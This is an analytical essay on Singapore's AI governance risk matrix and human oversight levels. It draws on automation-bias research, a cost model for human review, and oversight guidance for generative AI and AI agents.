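The company that rates the risk also pays for the oversight. If it makes a million decisions a year and each review costs $2, rating the harm "low" instead of "high" could save it $2 million a year. The saving can bias the ratings of even honest staff, who will find it easy to believe that errors are rare or harmless once they have settled on a commercial objective. Talbot (2018), who generally defends risk matrices, accepts that they can produce misleading ratings when used by people who are inexperienced or biased, or who have an agenda.

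The company also decides what counts as harm. If the food retailer counted damage to customers' health instead of unmet preferences, the same software might belong in a high-severity cell. More precise thresholds wouldn't correct this, because the company left out the harm before measuring anything. Krisper calls this problem "incompleteness" and concedes that quantitative methods have it too.

Companies have some reason to be careful, since harmed customers may leave or sue. That reason is weaker when the harm falls on people who bring in no money, such as rejected job applicants. There is also little outside pressure, because adoption is voluntary and companies use ISAGO to assess themselves. Allen and colleagues note that IMDA has statutory functions as both a development agency and a regulator. They think this dual role has probably suited Singapore's collaborative rulemaking, but it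 also gives IMDA a reason not to make AI more expensive to adopt.

An organization can reduce the conflict by having someone outside the team that wants the system check the rating. Mastercard, one of PDPC's examples of internal governance, gives each proposed AI project an initial risk score that takes into account its data and its effect on individuals. High-risk projects go to a council that includes the company's chief data, privacy and information security officers, while low-risk projects proceed without that review.

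This arrangement is better than leaving the whole decision to one team, but it depends heavily on the initial score. A team that wants to avoid the council has a reason to aim for a low score, and if it gets one, the council won't see the project. Mastercard could reduce the problem by having the council rescore a random sample of low-risk projects.

### Small losses repeated many times

A company can also rate each decision correctly and still overlook how much harm the decisions add up to. Krisper retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills ten pounds once a week. Under the American military standard of 1993, the first leak would arguably get a medium rating and the second a high rating. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

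Because AI systems make so many decisions, they are especially prone to causing small harms that add up to a large one. Suppose a company's payroll software rounds down working hours and underpays each employee by 50 cents per shift. The harm from each decision is trivial, so the company could choose human-out-of-the-loop by the same reasoning as in the food retailer example. But if 40,000 employees each work 250 shifts a year, the software makes ten million of these decisions and the employees lose $5 million. By comparison, a bank whose fraud software wrongly froze 100 accounts a year, at a cost of $2,000 each, would cause $200,000 in losses.

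Someone could reasonably worry more about the 100 frozen accounts than about the $5 million payroll error. Each employee loses $125 a year, which most could bear, while a frozen account might leave a family unable to pay the rent. But a company should know both totals before it compares the two, and the matrix gives it no reason to calculate them.

PDPC mentions risks that appear only at group level, but its matrix has no axis for them. Risk matrices in general have this problem. According to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, users can't add up the risks on a matrix, for example by deciding that a certain number of low risks equals a medium one.

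The NHS scale partly avoids this by including the number of people affected in its definition of severity, so an "impact on a large number of patients" belongs in the highest level. This works for a single event that harms many people at once, but less well for the payroll software, where each decision affects only one person, unless the assessor treats the rounding rule itself as the event, which would be better. Someone who compared the hours worked with the hours paid each month would probably find the error.

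### The case for a simple tool

Defenders of risk matrices mostly argue that critics expect too much of the tool. Vatanpour and colleagues partly confirmed the problem Cox had described but didn't want organisations to abandon matrices. They think a matrix can get staff talking about what could go wrong and how well prepared they are, as long as the result only informs the decision. This is compatible with PDPC's statement that probability and severity are not the only factors. Cox also advised using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind them.

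Singapore's matrix is probably worth having as a prompt for discussion. It makes a company consider severity and probability separately, and a manager who has thought only about the average error may realise that a rare one could be disastrous. The calculations above count against the matrix only when a company treats a cell as a measurement and uses it to decide where to assign its reviewers.

Other defences are less helpful to Singapore. Elmontsri, in *Review of the strengths and weaknesses of risk matrices*, calls matrices helpful tools despite their weaknesses, but his main example is the NHS matrix, which defines its levels in much more detail than Singapore's does. In another article, Talbot argues that Cox's criticisms are valid for poorly designed matrices, and adds that people rarely, if ever, use two-by-two matrices in practice. His argument may defend the larger grids that engineers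 use, but Singapore's matrix is two by two.

Companies may also be more likely to use simple tools, and a thorough method that nobody completes wouldn't protect anyone. DBS did consider the matrix for its money-laundering filter. *Governing AI*, from Singapore's Civil Service College, says that the Model Framework has served the country well and remains relevant for traditional AI. But this is a government institution's opinion of a government framework, and it concerns the whole framework, not the matrix specifically.

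The fact that people use risk matrices doesn't show that these tools improve decisions. According to JPT, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel couldn't find a published scientific study showing that they do, and they think the burden of proof is on those who recommend them. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis on the same research, adds that a matrix can look authoritative and rigorous. If so, a manager may trust a system's position in the matrix more than the guesses used to place it there.

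Lack of data, a common justification for rough categories, is less convincing for AI than for many other hazards. A lender whose software makes thousands of decisions a month can check a sample and count the mistakes, whereas an oil company will have had few or no catastrophic blowouts at its own wells to learn from. The lender still has to judge how severe the mistakes are, but it could record a few figures beside the cell: the number of decisions per year, the estimated error rate, and the harm from a typical mistake and from the worst one. These figures would preserve most of the information that the two categories discard, and would also show the total in a case like the payroll software.

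Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells professional information and software, recommends spending less time on whether a probability should score 3 or 4 and more on how accidents could happen and whether the controls against them are reliable. For AI, that would mean asking how a system could hurt someone and what would stop it. Two managers who can't agree whether a lender's error rate is "low" or "high" would learn more by reading 50 of its loan refusals than by debating the label.

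## Does putting a person in the loop reduce the harm?

A company that follows the matrix adds human involvement as the probability and severity of harm rise. This makes sense only if more involvement reduces harm. That is plausible, since a person may notice something the software missed, but neither axis measures how often this happens or how often the person replaces a good decision with a bad one.

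### When a review is worth its cost

A simple model, which isn't part of the Model Framework, shows what the assumption requires. Suppose the AI's decision has a probability *p* of being harmful, and each harmful decision causes a loss *S*. A reviewer stops a share *d* of the harmful decisions but wrongly overturns a share *f* of the good ones, at a loss of *H* each time. Each review costs *c*. Adding the reviewer is worthwhile when

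*pSd* − (1 − *p*)*fH* − *c* > 0

On average, the reviewer prevents a loss of *pSd* per decision, causes a loss of (1 − *p*)*fH* and costs *c* to employ, so review is worthwhile when *pSd* > (1 − *p*)*fH* + *c*. With a perfect reviewer (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0), this simplifies to the earlier rule for confidence thresholds, *pS* > *c*.

A hypothetical bank uses software to approve transfers. One approval in 1,000 lets through a fraud (*p* = 0.001), which costs a customer $10,000 (*S*). A reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of honest transfers (*f* = 0.01). Each wrong block costs the customer $100 (*H*), and each review costs the bank $2 (*c*). The table shows the approximate result per decision for two reviewers.

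| | Reviewer stops half the frauds (*d* = 0.5) | Reviewer stops a fifth (*d* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses prevented | $5 | $2 |
| Losses from blocking honest transfers | $1 | $1 |
| Cost of the review | $2 | $2 |
| Net result | Gain of $2 | Loss of $1 |

The two columns differ only in the reviewer. The probability and severity of harm are the same, so the software has the same place on the matrix in both. The bank breaks even with a reviewer who stops about 30% of frauds.

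The weaker reviewer still prevents $2 of customer losses for every $1 they cause, so a cautious bank might pay for the review anyway. But a reviewer who stopped less than about 10% of frauds would increase the total harm even if they worked for free.

Telling the reviewer to be stricter may not help. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem, in which a person has to tell what they are looking for from everything else. A more suspicious reviewer will probably stop more frauds but also block more honest customers. If *d* rose from 0.5 to 0.7 while *f* rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the bank's $2 gain would disappear.

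### How many errors reviewers catch

The main reason to expect a low *d* is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

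These results are close to the two values of *d* in the bank example. If the bank's reviewers did equally well, the bank would gain about $1.55 per decision with very experienced reviewers and lose about $1.02 with inexperienced ones. Its reviewers could easily do worse, because people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in the experiment were wrong, while the bank's reviewers would see one fraud in 1,000 transfers.

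Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a summer 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received error-free recommendations.

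The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. Part of the gap also reflects the value of correct advice. But the physicians had over 12 minutes per case, far more than most reviewers get. So having reviewers take the time to assess each output, which is ASEAN's remedy for rubber stamping, is probably not enough by itself.

Doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which researchers could hardly tell the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. The researchers concluded that the physicians with the chatbot weren't simply adopting its assessments. This is useful evidence against the most pessimistic view of automation bias. However, the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored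 the chatbot even when it was right, so the result doesn't show how many of its errors they would catch.

Some harms, such as discrimination, are nearly impossible to see in a single case. In a European Commission study, human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations (EU Policy Lab, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, 2025). They were just as likely to follow an AI system that had not been programmed to be fair as one that had. Interviews and workshops also showed that professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

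A reviewer who sees one loan refusal at a time can't tell that the software refuses women more often than men with the same finances. The pattern appears only in the totals, as with the earnings of Grab's drivers, and a company can compare totals at any level of human involvement.

### Whether a reviewer improves on the software alone

A company choosing between human-out-of-the-loop and human-in-the-loop needs to compare the software alone with the software plus a reviewer. Many experiments instead compare people who have AI help with people who don't, so they don't show whether adding a reviewer improves on the software alone.

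In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as in Singapore's human-in-the-loop approach. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

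The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone.

One group of researchers, whose results are among the 370, tested both situations with the same experimental design. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. The AI was also right 73% of the time when classifying pictures of birds, but people were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

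This is a problem for the matrix. Companies often automate a decision because the software makes fewer mistakes than their staff, and in those cases a reviewer is most likely to make the result less accurate, even when the severity rating is high.

The same pattern appears with newer AI. A second analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI's help did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

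These averages combine experiments with very different results. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

A more basic reason not to conclude that reviewers are useless is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, while the matrix is about harm. In a million transfers, the bank's software makes 1,000 mistakes. The better reviewer stops 500 of the frauds but blocks 9,990 honest transfers, so the number of mistakes rises to 10,490 and accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 99%. The bank and its customers are still about $2 million better off, because a fraud costs 100 times as much as a blocked transfer. In an experiment that reported only accuracy, this reviewer would look like a failure.

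Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and concluded that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, since an agency can use a faulty algorithm as long as someone signs off on its results.

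Green proposed that a government agency first justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit that justification for public approval. He didn't want governments to rely on unsupervised algorithms. Few companies would submit their software for public approval, but they could easily require the same kind of evidence. Singapore's matrix doesn't require it, so a company can choose human-in-the-loop for a high-severity system without testing whether its reviewers catch errors.

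### Ways to improve review

Researchers have had some success improving reviewers' performance. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on a trial with 72 physicians, who again assessed six cases with AI recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating derived from three AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

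The result is encouraging but imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The method also depends on the rating models not making the same mistake as the AI they check.

Explanations are a less reliable way to reduce overreliance on AI. Five studies with 731 participants, summarized in *AI Watchdog* (2026), found that explanations reduced it only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem independently. PDPC wants a human-in-the-loop to know which factors the AI used and how it weighted them. The five studies suggest that this information helps only if it makes errors easy to spot. Seeing that an invoice's account number has changed since last month will probably help a bank's reviewer more than a list of 40 weighted factors.

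A company can also have reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. This has reduced automation bias in some experiments. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people in which three interventions that forced people to think more made no difference to their assessments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Having reviewers judge first also removes much of the time saving, because they have to do the whole task themselves.

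Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having a person check all of it. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when each handled different parts of a task, but they caution that this doesn't prove the division caused the improvement. For example, an insurer could have software check the dates and amounts on a claim and an employee judge whether the claimant's account is believable.

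Whatever method a company uses, it should measure *d* instead of assuming it. In its framework for AI agents, IMDA recommends regular audits to check that human oversight remains effective. One way to do this is to insert a few known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers stop. The company should treat that count as optimistic, because planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones.

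### Supervising a system that rarely fails

A reviewer in the loop has to approve each decision, so they at least look at every harmful one before it takes effect. A supervisor over the loop has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what it is and take over in time. If they have a 70% chance of completing each step, they will stop only about a third of failures.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge explained why each step is difficult. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where an operator watches an automatic system and intervenes when it fails.

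Faults are hard to notice because even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, as earlier experiments on vigilance had shown. Automatic alarms can help, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

Understanding the problem takes time that a supervisor may not have. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who takes over at short notice has to act without that knowledge.

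Taking over also requires skills that fade without practice. A failing system probably needs unusual actions, so the operator has to be more skilled than average while badly out of practice. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the same kind of job, in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Decades later, Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* linked the problems Bainbridge had predicted to actual incidents and accidents.

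PDPC's 2020 definition of human-over-the-loop requires the supervisor to be able to take over. A company can satisfy this by installing the right controls, but the controls don't ensure that the supervisor is paying attention or knows enough to use them.

Bainbridge recommended alarms, a period of manual control in each shift, and practice on simulators. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. Companies such as IBM and TAIGER reduced human review as their systems proved reliable. This is a sensible way to save time on routine cases, but if the remaining staff are supposed to take over in an emergency, they need more training as the system becomes more reliable.

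### When the system is too fast for a person

PDPC acknowledges in its footnote on feasibility that nobody can approve each trade in high-speed trading. Yet a faster system can do more damage before anyone reacts, so the need for speed can remove human oversight where it appears most necessary under the matrix.

Suppose a faulty trading program places 100 bad orders a second and loses $100 on each. If a supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice and stop it, the program will lose $300,000. An automatic limit that halts trading once losses reach $20,000 would stop it after two seconds without anyone having to watch.

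Bainbridge had a stricter rule for failures that happen within seconds. She wrote that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, and that nobody should build the process if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. PDPC treats the infeasibility of human review as a reason for less human involvement, while Bainbridge treated it as a reason for better engineering or for abandoning the project. Her rule is better for severe harms because it requires the company to replace the missing person with another safeguard. PDPC's general advice to consider alternatives to AI would fit here, but PDPC doesn't connect it to systems too fast for a person to review.

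A company should also check whether the speed is necessary. A trading firm may lose its whole advantage if it waits a minute, but most loan applicants can wait a day for an answer. If a lender calls human review "unfeasible", it probably means that review is expensive. The model already includes that expense as *c*, which the lender has to weigh against the losses that review would prevent.

Automatic shutdown is the obvious fallback for a fast system, and Bainbridge recommended it where stopping is simple and cheap. A bank can suspend automatic transfers and queue them for staff. An aircraft in flight or a driverless car on a motorway can't just switch off, so its designers need to plan for failures beforehand.

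### Safeguards that do not depend on approving every decision

In the model, a reviewer's approval reduces harm only through *d*. Other safeguards may work better because a company can use them to lower *p* or *S*.

Limits set in advance lower the severity of harm (*S*). If the bank's software can approve transfers only up to $1,000, no single mistake it makes can cost a customer more than that, even if staff are inattentive. Employees can then approve the few larger transfers, where each review prevents a larger expected loss.

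*Confidence thresholds*, like the one DBS uses, direct reviewers to doubtful cases. They work only if the software is less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small language model, and over 420 people recruited online, on questions ranging from science to detecting deception. The AI alone answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly. Sending questions to people when the AI's confidence was low raised this only to 69.3%.

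Human involvement could add little, because the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI was also about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so the threshold couldn't be used to identify those questions.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure of. People's accuracy on these rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly where the AI was wrong. The participants weren't specialists, so a bank's fraud investigators might do much better.

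The quality of the confidence scores also affects how many cases people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. Two such systems could fall in the same cell of the matrix, although one needs about a third more human review.

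*Sampling* means checking a random selection of decisions, usually after they take effect. It can't prevent the first harm from a fault, but it can reveal errors that a confidence threshold misses. Finding those errors may help more than improving the reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to flag suspicious payments for people to correct in an American food assistance programme. In the simulation, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target when people reviewed only the flagged cases and corrected every real error among them. The number rose to 24 when people corrected just 60% of the flagged errors but ordinary review also covered unflagged cases.

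A company can also use samples to decide whether it still needs full review. As a rule of thumb, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests dividing three by the highest error rate at which skipping review would be acceptable, and requiring that many checks without an error. A bank that could accept one fraud in 1,000 transfers would need 3,000 clean checks. If one in 1,000 transfers were in fact fraudulent, the bank would have only about a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000.

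By the same rule, a company that could accept a fatal error only once in 10 million decisions would need to check 30 million decisions and find no fatal errors, which is impractical for most systems. For harm that is severe but very improbable, the company has to rely mainly on limits and careful design rather than sampling.

*Recourse after the fact* lowers *S* for repairable harms. If quick refunds cut the harm from each fraud from $10,000 to $4,000, reviewing every transfer would lose about $1 per decision even with the better reviewer, and the bank could reasonably stop. Recourse depends on victims discovering the harm and getting a prompt answer. A customer will notice $10,000 missing from an account, but a job applicant may never learn that software wrongly rejected them.

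### Reasons for involvement other than catching errors

Someone could accept all the evidence about weak reviewers and still want a person involved, because people do more than catch mistakes.

One reason is accountability. Software can't answer for a bad decision, so people want someone who can. But an employee who approves a transfer every five seconds is a poor choice. Green warned that oversight rules let vendors and agencies shift the blame for an algorithm's failures onto low-level staff. It would be fairer to hold responsible whoever can change the software, hire more reviewers or shut the system down, and that person doesn't have to approve individual decisions.

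*Contestability*, the ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered, also needs a person with authority. An applicant who thinks a lender used the wrong income figure should be able to reach someone who can look at the evidence and change the result. The lender can provide this without having someone approve each refusal in advance. The person who hears the appeal will also know the applicant's objection, which an ordinary reviewer doesn't.

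The best argument for involving a person before the decision is that they can look into unusual cases. Suppose a loan applicant earned very little last year because of cancer treatment and has since returned to a well-paid job. Software that scores last year's income may refuse her, but a loan officer can ask what happened. Experiments tend to miss this benefit because researchers usually need questions with a known right answer to measure accuracy.

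Green notes that discretion, the freedom to depart from the rules, lets officials respond to individual circumstances but also raises fears of biased or arbitrary treatment. A loan officer who makes an exception for the cancer patient may also make one for an applicant who reminds him of his son. Lenders can reduce this risk by having officers record why they overruled the software and later comparing the exceptions.

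Green says some decisions require human judgement to be just, because they involve ethical questions about a particular person's circumstances. A defendant could reasonably want a judge to consider his case even if software predicted reoffending more accurately. The matrix's two axes, probability and severity of harm, don't identify such decisions. Automatic emergency braking in a car, for example, can affect whether someone lives or dies, but it doesn't require a person to consider anyone's circumstances.

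## Does the matrix fit generative AI and AI agents?

PDPC designed the matrix around cases like a bank refusing a loan, where the bank makes one decision about one applicant and knows what the software is for. The matrix counts a harm only if it results from a decision about the individual or organisation that suffers it, so a company has to know what its system decides, and about whom, before placing it on the grid. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, often makes no such decision. An AI agent, which plans a task and carries it out with software tools, may make dozens in an hour, and the company can't list them in advance.

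### Text models without a fixed use

Suppose a company gives its employees a chatbot that runs on a general-purpose language model. One employee asks it to shorten an email, and another asks how long she can safely work near an open drum of solvent. A badly shortened email takes a minute to fix, but a wrong answer about the solvent could put her in hospital. No single cell of the matrix would be right for both uses of the chatbot.

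Harm can also reach people outside the conversation. If an employee asks for background on a competitor and the chatbot invents a fraud conviction for the competitor's founder, the founder suffers when the employee repeats the claim. He isn't a user or a customer, and nobody made a decision about him, so PDPC's axes, read literally, don't cover the harm to him.

The obvious fix is to rate each use instead of the model. An insurer could rate a chatbot that gives branch opening hours separately from one that tells customers whether their policy covers cancer treatment. This works well if the insurer builds each chatbot for a narrow purpose and has it decline everything else. An open-ended assistant is harder to rate because employees can find new uses for it at any time. Their employer can rate the common uses and forbid the worst ones, but it then relies on employees to recognise a forbidden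 use.

The three levels of human involvement also suit some uses better than others. An employee who edits an AI draft before sending it is a human-in-the-loop by default. But a customer may act on a chatbot's reply at once, so a supervisor who reads the conversation later can only correct a mistake, not prevent it. Having staff approve every reply could prevent mistakes, but it would remove most of the chatbot's usefulness. The insurer would probably do better to limit the chatbot's topics and pass questions about coverage to an employee.

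### What the guidance on generative AI kept

Singapore's guidance on generative AI gives companies little help with this choice. AI Verify Foundation's 2024 *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* doesn't include the matrix or the three levels. It covers nine areas, including incident reporting, security and content provenance (ways of showing where an image or text came from). The foundation says that the principles of the 2020 framework remain relevant and that it extends them, but it also describes that framework as guidance for traditional AI. Companies can still use the matrix, but they have no instructions for applying it to a text model.

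One reason may be that much of the 2024 guidance is for model developers, who can't know what every customer will do with their models. For the most powerful models, AI Verify Foundation suggests that policymakers define risk thresholds above which additional oversight applies. The government would then rate whole models, instead of companies rating individual decisions. That makes sense for dangers to national security, but it won't help the insurer decide whether an employee should check its chatbot's answers.

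Two smaller passages are more useful to a company deploying AI. A footnote suggests assessing the model's confidence as it generates content, to flag where a person needs to verify the result. This is the same confidence threshold as before, and it also fails when the model's confidence is high but its output is wrong. The guidance also reproduces the European Union's definition of a serious AI incident, which includes death, serious damage to health, and serious harm to property or the environment. The EU uses it to decide which incidents companies must report, but a company could also use it to define "high severity", which PDPC never did.

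In 2025 ASEAN issued a supplement on generative AI for policymakers, with the same nine headings as Singapore's 2024 framework. The definitions, recommendations and practices in ASEAN's 2024 Guide continue to apply unless the supplement specifies otherwise. Under that general rule, the matrix, the risk bands and the three levels of human involvement carry over to generative AI.

The Guide's definition of harm also suits the new risks badly, because it covers only people involved with the system. ASEAN lists deepfakes (realistic but fake images or recordings) and intellectual property infringement among these risks, and the victims of either may have had no involvement with the system. A government that adapts the two texts should widen the definition before it copies the matrix.

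### A task with fifty steps

Agents are harder to place in the matrix than chatbots because they act as well as write. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents have no agreed exact definition, but that they usually plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. An agent that restocks an office might compare prices, log in to suppliers' websites, place orders and update the accounts. The company decides only to hand over the task, and the agent makes the remaining decisions, which may differ from week to week.

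The number of steps changes the probability of harm. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of a harmful error and the errors are independent. The chance of getting through 50 steps without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 60.5%, so the chance of at least one harmful error is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

If the company draws the line between low and high probability at 10%, each step falls well below it, but a task with eleven or more steps exceeds it. To keep the risk of a 50-step task at 1%, the agent could make a harmful error only about once in 5,000 steps. A company that tests an agent on single steps may therefore greatly underestimate the risk of whole tasks.

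Errors in a real task aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may get every later step wrong, while one that checks its work halfway through may catch its own mistake. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads other agents to order too much or too little stock. In the extreme case, an agent would complete 99% of tasks perfectly and get every step wrong in the other 1%. The chance of at least one error in a task would be only 1%, but the average would still be half an error per task, and the few bad tasks would be disastrous. A single probability can't distinguish this agent from one that makes one small error in every second task.

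### Rating each action

A company can respond to the 39.5% by rating the agent's actions separately. This makes more sense than having an employee approve all 50 steps, which could take as much work as doing the task. The table rates the actions of a hypothetical agent that handles suppliers' invoices.

| Action | Harm if it goes wrong | Can someone undo it? | Reasonable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
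| Read an invoice file | Little by itself | Nothing to undo | A log, no approval |
| Pay $200 to a regular supplier | Small loss | Usually | A daily spending limit |
| Pay $20,000 to a new account | Large loss | Often not | Approval beforehand |
| Delete payment records | Loss of evidence | Only from a backup | Approval, or no permission to delete |

If a 50-step task consists of 47 file reads, two large payments and a deletion, an employee who reviews only the payments and the deletion approves three actions instead of 50. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one of those three actions goes wrong is about 3%, or about 1.5% if the employee stops half of the errors. Errors in the file reads still happen, but most of them matter much less.

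This approach has two weaknesses. First, a misread invoice becomes serious when the agent pays the wrong amount, and an employee approving the payment can't notice the error if the request shows only the amount and the supplier's name. The request should also show the invoice. Second, actions that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. For example, an agent that reads a customer's file and then posts on the company's website may publish the customer's address.

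Dayos, a business software company, rated actions in a similar way before it let an agent handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed and how feasible human oversight was, according to the second version of the agent framework, which IMDA published in May 2026.

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, are low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles them with the person who asked, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
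- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve.
- The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Dayos used the matrix's severity axis but not its probability axis, perhaps because a company can't estimate probability for a new agent. Dayos's other two questions appear in PDPC's 2020 footnote. Dayos also needed a fourth option, keeping the agent off a task altogether, which isn't among the matrix's three levels of human involvement.

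Its idea of reversibility may be too generous, though. If the agent resets a password for the wrong person, another reset restores the account but doesn't undo whatever that person read, and an audit may be two weeks away. IMDA reports that Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licensing costs but doesn't report how often the agent makes mistakes.

### How Singapore now assesses and limits agents

The government launched the agent framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the digital ministry, it builds on the foundations of the 2020 framework. IMDA keeps the two ideas behind the matrix by defining risk as a function of likelihood and impact. But to assess risk, it lists factors that raise likelihood or impact instead of using a grid as PDPC did.

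Impact depends on how much error is tolerable in the agent's field, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its changes are easy to reverse. Likelihood depends on how freely the agent chooses its own steps, how complex the task is, and how exposed the agent is to outside systems that may contain untrustworthy data. In May IMDA added two more factors. One is whether an outside party supplies or operates the agent, which may limit what the company can see and control. The other is how complex the whole system is, for instance whether several agents hand work to one another.

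These factors are an improvement because a company can check most of them before deployment. For example, an engineer can look up whether an agent has permission to write to a database, but would have to estimate how likely it is to write the wrong thing. However, IMDA sets no weights or thresholds, so two companies could still rate the same agent differently.

The treatment of autonomy is also somewhat circular, like Hong Kong's scale. IMDA says that an agent's autonomy depends partly on the level of human involvement, but autonomy also helps determine the risk, which is supposed to guide human involvement. The same remedy applies, which is to rate the agent first as if it were unsupervised and then judge the "residual risk", IMDA's term for the risk that remains after safeguards.

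IMDA's guidance on agents differs most from the matrix in its remedies. It asks companies to restrict the agent first, by giving it only the tools and data it needs, writing procedures for it to follow, and preparing ways to take it offline. The agent should have its own identity so that staff can trace what it did. As a rule of thumb, employees shouldn't be able to give it more access than they have themselves.

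In the May version, IMDA adds that companies should prefer limits the agent can't get around by misreading an instruction. For example, removing a tool is a stronger limit than telling the agent in its prompt not to use it. IMDA applies the same reasoning to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent that can do almost anything its owner can do on a computer. It recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one all-powerful agent. A narrow role gives an agent a known use, which makes it much easier to rate on the matrix.

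PDPC's compendium describes how the drug company MSD chose one level of oversight for one model. IMDA reports that MSD now has five levels of agency for its agents, based on factors such as what an agent may do, which data it uses and how people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, and those at the top need software that enforces the company's rules while they run.

### Approval at chosen points

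IMDA describes four levels of human involvement with agents, which it adapted from work at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. The last column's comparison with the 2020 terms is an interpretation.

| Level | What the person does | Nearest 2020 term |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every step | Human-in-the-loop |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can step in at any time | Between in and over the loop |
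| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | Between in and over the loop |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit later | Human-out-of-the-loop, if nobody can intervene |

The two middle levels have no exact equivalent in PDPC's 2020 framework, because PDPC assumed that a person either approves decisions or supervises them. With an agent, the same person can do both within one task. IMDA therefore asks companies to define checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval. It suggests checkpoints for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as permanent deletion, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own, such as for purchases above a certain amount.

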